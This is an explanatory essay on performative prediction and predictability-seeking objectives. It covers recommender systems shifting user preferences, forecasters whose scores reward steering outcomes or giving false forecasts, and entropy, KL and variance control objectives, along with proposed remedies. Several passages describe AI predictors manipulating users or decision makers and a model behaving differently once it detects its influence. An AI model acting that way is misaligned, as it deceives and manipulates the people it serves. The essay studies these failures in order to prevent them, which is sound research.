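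Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of selecting among models in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their simplest task, a model predicted two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other on the next step. Models trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this. Population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst models in a group with copies of the best, often produced models that did, especially when the group was large and replacement was frequent.

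In a second task, cooperating reduced an agent's reward by half a point immediately and increased it by one point on the next step. The learning algorithm was set to count only the immediate reward, so the agent should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without any selection among agents. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated on the previous step.

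These learners had no model of their own influence, so training can favour a predictor's effect on the world even when the predictor doesn't understand that effect. However, the tasks were deliberately tiny, and the researchers built in an easy way for the learners to benefit from steering.

### Do recommender systems make people predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that this has already happened on a large scale. Social media companies use recommender systems to choose what each user sees, often to get more clicks. In *Human Compatible*, in a passage quoted by the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), he says that the way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. In a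 2023 written statement to a US Senate forum, he listed this among the risks of current systems, saying that they turn people into "more predictable consumers of content".

A recommender that maximizes clicks can benefit from making its users more predictable. If a user is equally likely to want either of two articles, a recommender that shows one of them gets a click half the time. If the user always wants the same kind, it can get a click every time. But maximizing clicks is different from maximizing predictability, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives the recommender no clicks. A system scored only on its predictions would score well on such users, and could also raise its score by driving away those who are hard to predict.

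Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed more and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The simulation supports the claim that a training method can speed up such changes, but it isn't evidence that real people change this way, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to do so.

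*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommenders that plan for long-term engagement have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Its evidence also comes from simulated users.

The 2021 blog post accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would manipulate preferences but doubted that systems at the time did. Making people more predictable is hard, and any benefit might be lost in noise or be much smaller than the benefit of showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new video channel may also make their next clicks easier to predict without changing what they want.

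Russell acknowledged the gap in the evidence in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). He said that algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that companies keep the data needed to check this private. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) does cite experiments and field data from real users, including a 2013 study of how the ratings shown with recommended products affect people's preferences when they use them. This is evidence that recommendations influence people, but Russell's claim also requires that users become more predictable as a result, and that training favours recommenders because they have this effect.

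More recent work has strengthened the theory more than the field evidence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that firms with influential enough predictions can steer populations toward more profitable outcomes. This explains why the effect is most likely to be found on the largest platforms, but it isn't a measure of how often they produce it.

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it, then penalizing changes outside a range considered safe. The range can be based on how preferences would have changed without the recommender. Someone has to choose the range, and the estimate depends on a model learned from past behaviour. A simpler option is to train recommenders to plan only a short way ahead. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses this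 but suggests that penalizing preference changes may work better. The Q-learning result shows that even an agent designed to ignore the future may act as if it takes the future into account.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that other learners would benefit from its steering. This nearly eliminated steering in most versions of the two small tasks but didn't work well in the news simulation.

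### Training on the past

The most direct remedy for forecasters is to hold the outcome distribution fixed while adjusting the forecast, as training on past events does. The forecaster then gets no credit for changing the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this approach leads to honest forecasts when it converges.

The initial forecast determines where this training converges. If the newspaper in the bank example repeatedly updates its forecast to match the latest probability of a run, any initial forecast below 60% drifts to 10%, and any above 60% drifts to 90%. Depositors may therefore face a 90% chance of a run even though nobody chose that outcome for its predictability. Such training also doesn't rule out Hudson's case, in which a model behaves differently once it detects that it has influence.

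Spreading influence among many forecasters also helps. In a prediction market, traders bet on an event, and the price serves as the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price is close to an honest forecast when each trader has little influence. For yes-or-no events, Chan (2022) combines scoring with audits in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

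### Forecasting each possible response

A forecaster can also say what would happen under each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose a government orders social distancing only if a forecast gives Covid-19 cases more than a 50% chance of rising, and cases rise only without distancing. Any forecast that gives just one probability of a rise is then wrong, because a probability above 50% leads to distancing, which prevents the rise, and a lower one doesn't. The forecast "cases will rise without distancing and stay low with it" is correct whatever the government does.

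This replaces one way of steering with another, because the forecaster can now influence which action people choose. Hudson retells an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to choose the first action and expects a score of −0.69. A forecaster who falsely gives the first action a probability of 0.2 leads the decision maker to choose the second and expects a higher score, −0.56. The false forecast doesn't lower the score because nobody takes the first action, so the forecast is never tested.

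Hudson proposes scoring each forecaster by their own logarithmic score minus the average of the others' scores. If an action makes the outcome more predictable, everyone's logarithmic score rises equally and the gain cancels. The decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast. If one forecaster lies about the first action and another tells the truth, the decision maker takes that action and the liar expects to finish 0.22 behind. If both lie, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the truth.

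Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action with this scoring, and that no scoring rule can guarantee this without such competition unless it treats some outcomes differently from others. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models to account for their effect on the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen actions and less accurate about the rest, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both the decisions and the accuracy for all actions improved. Competition between two different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, faster and more completely than history-only training did. Hudson designed the training to give models an incentive to steer decisions,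 so the experiment tests competition as a remedy but doesn't measure how often the problem arises.

### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the entropy from the score. The score would then estimate only how far the forecast is from the true distribution, so every honest forecast would get the same perfect score, and announcing the run would score no higher than reporting a 70% chance of survival.

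The distance between the forecast and the true probability is difficult to estimate from outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, it can be estimated from two independent outcomes under the same forecast f. If y₁ and y₂ are 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average of (f − y₁)(f − y₂) is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. A single outcome cannot provide such an estimate, which is a problem for events that happen only once, such as a bank's failure. Even where the method works, it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it.

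To give the forecaster a reason to save it, Boeken and colleagues suggest a score for decision problems that combines the decision maker's utility with a proper scoring rule. This requires the decision maker to say how much each outcome is worth, which Hudson's method was designed to avoid.

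## Can a goal be built into an entropy or variance objective?

A forecaster has a reason to save a bank only if its score includes the value of saving it. Designers can likewise build a goal into an entropy or variance objective. Wentworth showed in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that maximizing any expected utility is equivalent to making the world's description as short as possible in a suitably chosen code.

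### Describing the world in a chosen code

A code assigns a string of symbols to each possible state of the world. An efficient code gives short strings to common states, as Morse code gives "e" a single dot. A code that is ideal for a reference distribution q uses about log₂(1/q(x)) bits for state x. In Wentworth's example, a builder's code has shorter strings for worlds with a finished house than for worlds with piles of lumber, so turning the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

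To encode a utility function u, the designer picks any positive number α and sets

q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / S

where S is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The description of state x then takes log₂ S − αu(x) bits. The average length, which is the cross-entropy, is therefore a constant minus α times the expected utility, and minimizing it maximizes expected utility.

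In the garbage example, suppose clean streets have a utility of 1, full streets have a utility of 0, and α is 1. Then S is 2 + 1 = 3, so clean streets take 0.58 bits to describe and full streets take 1.58.

| Policy | Expected utility | Entropy | Average description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean every day | 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.78 bits |
| Never clean | 0 | 0 | 1.58 bits |

Cleaning is now the better choice because the designer fixed the code in advance. Minimizing plain entropy would let the agent choose its own code, because entropy is the cross-entropy under the code that best fits the actual outcomes.

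An outcome with a short description in this sense need not be simple. One commenter, who wanted a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, objected that every hole makes the wall more complex. Wentworth answered that the code can assign even longer strings to smooth walls than to walls with holes.

Unbounded utilities are harder to encode. If every paperclip adds 1 to the utility and there is no limit on their number, S is infinite and no valid reference distribution exists. Wentworth therefore compares description lengths instead of calculating them. A world with one more paperclip always has a description α bits shorter, even though each description would be infinitely long. Worlds can still be ranked this way, although no actual code corresponds to the ranking.

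### Coin flips in place of utilities

Wentworth answered the garbage objection with a different construction, which minimizes plain entropy but changes the variable. If utility has an upper limit, the designer can subtract a constant so that no utility is positive. An outcome with utility U then generates a list Z of coin flips with −U bits of entropy. For example, an outcome with a utility of −3 generates three fair flips. A biased coin supplies any fraction of a bit.

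Suppose clean streets have a utility of 0 and full streets −1. Each evening, an official writes down 0 if the streets are clean, and tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1 if they are full. If the city never cleans, this record has an entropy of 1 bit. If it cleans every day, the streets are still full on 20% of evenings, so the official writes 1 on 10% of evenings and the entropy is 0.47 bits. Minimizing the record's entropy therefore makes the city clean its streets.

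Wentworth claimed more than this, namely that minimizing the entropy of Z is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. This is true of the conditional entropy H(Z|U), which equals −E[U] by construction. But he specified the unconditional entropy, which also includes mutual information:

H(Z) = −E[U] + I(U; Z)

The extra term can change the agent's choice. Compare a certain utility of −2 with an even chance of −1 or −3. Both have an expected utility of −2. Suppose every list has three places, with zeros in the unused ones. The certain option produces four equally likely lists, so its entropy is 2 bits. With the gamble, a utility of −1 produces 000 or 100, and a utility of −3 produces any of the eight lists. The lists 000 and 100 therefore each have a probability of

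½ × ½ + ½ × ⅛ = 5/16

and the other six each have a probability of 1/16. The entropy is

2 × (5/16) × log₂(16/5) + 6 × (1/16) × log₂ 16 ≈ 2.55 bits

An entropy minimizer prefers the certain option, although both options have the same expected utility. It would even choose a certain utility of −2.5 over the gamble. The agent's caution depends on how the designer records the coin flips. Without the zeros, the length of the list would reveal the utility, and the gamble's entropy would rise to 3 bits.

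Scaling up the utilities makes the error smaller. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of U, which is 1 bit for this gamble. If the designer multiplies every utility by 100, the gamble has an entropy of at most 201 bits, while a certain utility of −2.5 has 250 bits. The agent then gives up at most 0.01 of the original units of expected utility for certainty. The construction can therefore come as close to expected utility as the designer likes, but the designer has to assign a utility to every outcome first, and maximizing that utility directly would be simpler.

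### Hitting the peak or matching the spread

A reference distribution can also be a target to match. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, compared minimizing cross-entropy with minimizing KL divergence. They used a reference with two overlapping bell-shaped peaks and had an optimizer adjust the centres and widths of two other bell curves under each objective. Minimizing cross-entropy produced one extremely sharp spike at the reference's highest point, while minimizing KL divergence reproduced the reference almost exactly.

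Matching a reference can require giving up a better result, as it did for the animal that passed over a room with constant food. Suppose the city buys equipment that can keep the streets clean every day at no extra cost. Minimizing cross-entropy makes the city use it every day, while minimizing the KL divergence makes the city leave some garbage to match the reference.

| α | Clean days when minimizing cross-entropy | Clean days when minimizing KL divergence |
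|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% |

α only changes the units for an agent that maximizes expected utility, but for an agent that minimizes KL divergence, it also determines how much utility the agent gives up for variety. Millidge and colleagues note that the two objectives agree when the reference distribution is sharply peaked.

Millidge and colleagues suggest that KL minimization may explain probability matching, which psychologists observe in choice experiments. If one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time. They then get a reward on 82% of trials, compared with 90% if they always chose the better option. Millidge and colleagues argue that the extra exploration may make up for the loss when the environment keeps changing and has structure to learn. Their argument relies on the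 same entropy term that produced curiosity in expected free energy. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) likewise includes the search for rare observations in its objective, so it needs no separate exploration bonus.

Wentworth's post gives a way to make the two objectives agree. Suppose an agent chooses whether a coin toss or a die roll will determine an outcome. If the description of the world includes both results regardless of which one the agent uses, the description's entropy is 3.58 bits either way. If the reference distribution also gives all the added results equal probability, KL divergence and cross-entropy differ only by a constant.

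Leon Lang, who reviewed the post, thought Wentworth had put the two distributions in the KL divergence in the wrong order. In Wentworth's order, a perfectly clean city would have an infinite divergence, because the reference distribution gives garbage some probability and the city's distribution gives it none.

### Paying to change what would happen anyway

KL control uses the divergence as a penalty for acting. In the version from *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. Its objective adds a penalty for each state to the KL divergence of the chosen probabilities from the passive dynamics, which describe what the system would do without control. The state penalties define the goal, and the divergence discourages unnecessary intervention.

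Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin with a cost of 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can bias the coin, but the divergence from a fair coin is added to the cost. Leaving the coin fair has an expected cost of 0.5, and forcing tails has a cost of ln 2, or about 0.69, all from divergence. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the agent reduces the probability of heads to 0.27.

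*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) gives the general solution for whole sequences of states, which multiplies each sequence's passive probability by exp(−cost) and rescales the results. This makes some hard control problems much easier to compute. In one of the paper's tests, the program moved 40 blocks among eight positions, and the state cost was the entropy of the blocks' distribution over the positions. This cost is lowest when all the blocks are in one stack, wherever that stack is. In another test, there was no state cost, and the final state was specified as a tower of four blocks at position 3. The program took apart the tower at position 1 and rebuilt it at position 3.

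Penalizing departures from the passive dynamics can bring back the preference for doing nothing. Suppose the wind clears the streets on 1% of days if nobody sweeps, and full streets carry a penalty of 1. The optimal KL controller raises the share of clean days only to 2.7%. If the penalty is 10, the share rises to 99.6%. If the wind never clears the streets, the controller never does either, however large the penalty, because the method gives zero probability to anything that cannot happen passively. Todorov includes this rule to exclude physically impossible moves. A designer can avoid the problem by basing the passive dynamics on random choices among the available actions, including sweeping. *KL-learning* (2011) suggests giving every allowed move equal probability.

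Kappen and colleagues use a hunting game to show how much the weight on divergence from random wandering matters. Two hunters could each catch a hare worth 2, or cooperate to catch a stag worth 10. They each caught a hare when the weight was high, but caught the stag together when it was a hundredth as large.

KL control also assumes that the agent can reshape all the randomness in the system. *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost* (Bušić and Meyn, 2018) gives the example of wind acting on a vehicle, where the standard solution may change the probabilities of the wind itself. The paper develops a method that leaves the probabilities of such disturbances unchanged. According to *KL-learning*, designers also can't choose the control penalty freely, because the divergence determines it. The agent never makes a move with certainty unless it is the only move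 allowed.

### Floors and targets

The most direct way to build a goal into a variance objective is to require a minimum average reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a process that deposits material on manufactured components. The main aim is to deposit as much as possible, and a secondary aim is to keep the components alike. An engineer could consider only the plans that deposit enough on average and choose the one with the lowest variance.

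A floor on the mean reward rules out a guaranteed reward below it, but gives the agent no reason to exceed it. For example, the free lottery ticket pays 100 with probability 0.1. If the agent's average reward must be at least 5, it minimizes variance by accepting the ticket half the time. If the floor is zero, the agent never accepts, and if the floor is above 10, no policy can meet it. The designer therefore has to know roughly what average reward is achievable.

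A floor is closely related to a target. *Time-Inconsistent Mean-Utility Portfolio Selection with Moving Target* (2014) converts minimizing variance at a fixed mean into minimizing the average squared distance from a fixed target. This works because the two quantities differ only by a constant once the mean is fixed. The target need not equal the required mean. In the lottery ticket example, a required mean of 5 corresponds to a target of 50, at which accepting and declining have the same squared error.

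Squared distance from a target penalizes results that are too good as well as too bad. Suppose the target is 30 and an agent with nothing is offered a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 100. Accepting the ticket has an average squared error of 0.9 × 30² + 0.1 × 70² = 1,300, while declining it has an error of 900, so the agent declines because the prize would overshoot the target. Penalizing overshoot is appropriate for the weight of paper, where too much is also a fault, but not for money.

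An agent can avoid this problem if it can set aside the excess. Dang and Forsyth (2016) show that once an investor's wealth passes a threshold, withdrawing cash is an optimal mean-variance strategy. If the ticket holder can count only 30 of the prize toward the target and set aside the other 70, the error of accepting falls to 810 and the agent takes the ticket. The monotone correction to the mean-variance objective worked similarly.

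The agent must not be free to choose its target by squared error alone. If it could, it would simply be minimizing variance, because the mean has the smallest average squared distance from the outcomes. *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection* (2026) describes an investor who chooses both a target and a strategy, with an objective that also includes expected wealth. Without that term, the investor would choose current wealth as the target and never trade.

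With the term included, the target still depends on the agent's own performance. In the ordinary mean-variance objective with penalty β, the best target is 1/(2β) above the agent's mean. With β = 0.02, this is 25 above the mean, which is also where extra reward started to lower the agent's score.

### Task rewards and remembered examples

Surprise-minimizing agents have no task-specific goal, so Berseth and colleagues added SMiRL's reward to an ordinary task reward, weighted so that the two were similar in size. The combined reward sped up learning in Tetris and Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to walk sooner and with fewer falls. They expected the combination to help in tasks that require avoiding unpredictable events, such as falling or dying.

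Where predictability and success conflict, the result depends on the weight given to entropy. Suppose the city's reward is the share of days with clean streets minus w times the entropy. Cleaning every day scores 0.8 − 0.72w and never cleaning scores 0, so the city stops cleaning if w is above about 1.1. In more complicated tasks, a designer may not know this threshold in advance.

Another repair is to put examples of the goal in the agent's memory. SMiRL normally starts each episode with no record of earlier states, but Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris agent's record with a picture of a desired board, such as a box or a checkerboard. Similar boards then had low surprise under the density, so the agent arranged its pieces to resemble the picture. For the walking task, they started the record with eight examples of walking, each 256 steps long. The robot learned faster and fell less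 often than with the combined reward alone.

A density seeded with desired states works like a reference distribution only while the seeds have enough influence. SMiRL keeps adding the agent's own states to the data used to fit the density. If a designer supplies 10 desired states, they make up half of the data after 10 steps and a tenth after 90. If the agent fails early, the density may therefore come to assign high probability to failure states. Freezing the density would prevent this and turn the objective into cross-entropy with a fixed reference.

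The examples also have to suit the density. The Tetris density treats each cell separately, so a checkerboard and its inverse would together give every cell a 50% chance of being full. Every board would then be equally surprising, and the two examples would convey no goal.

### Choosing what to make predictable

Berseth and colleagues suggest that designers could specify tasks by choosing what the agent observes, without writing a reward. In the heating example, running the heater at half every day makes fuel use perfectly predictable but leaves the room at 25 or 45 °C, depending on the weather. Running it at half only on cold days keeps the room at 25 °C but makes fuel use vary. An entropy minimizer could choose the first policy if it observes only the fuel gauge, and the second if it observes only the thermometer.

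With the thermometer, the agent could still hold the room at 45 °C. A yes-or-no comfort sensor doesn't help either, since it always gives the same reading in a room that is never comfortable. The coin-flip record avoids this problem only because the designer made bad outcomes noisier than good ones.

Berseth and colleagues also propose that surprise minimization might limit the damage from a badly specified reward, by discouraging unusual behavior that the designer probably didn't intend. This would help if the agent's usual behavior were acceptable, but in a city where the streets are normally full of garbage, it would discourage the agent from sweeping them.
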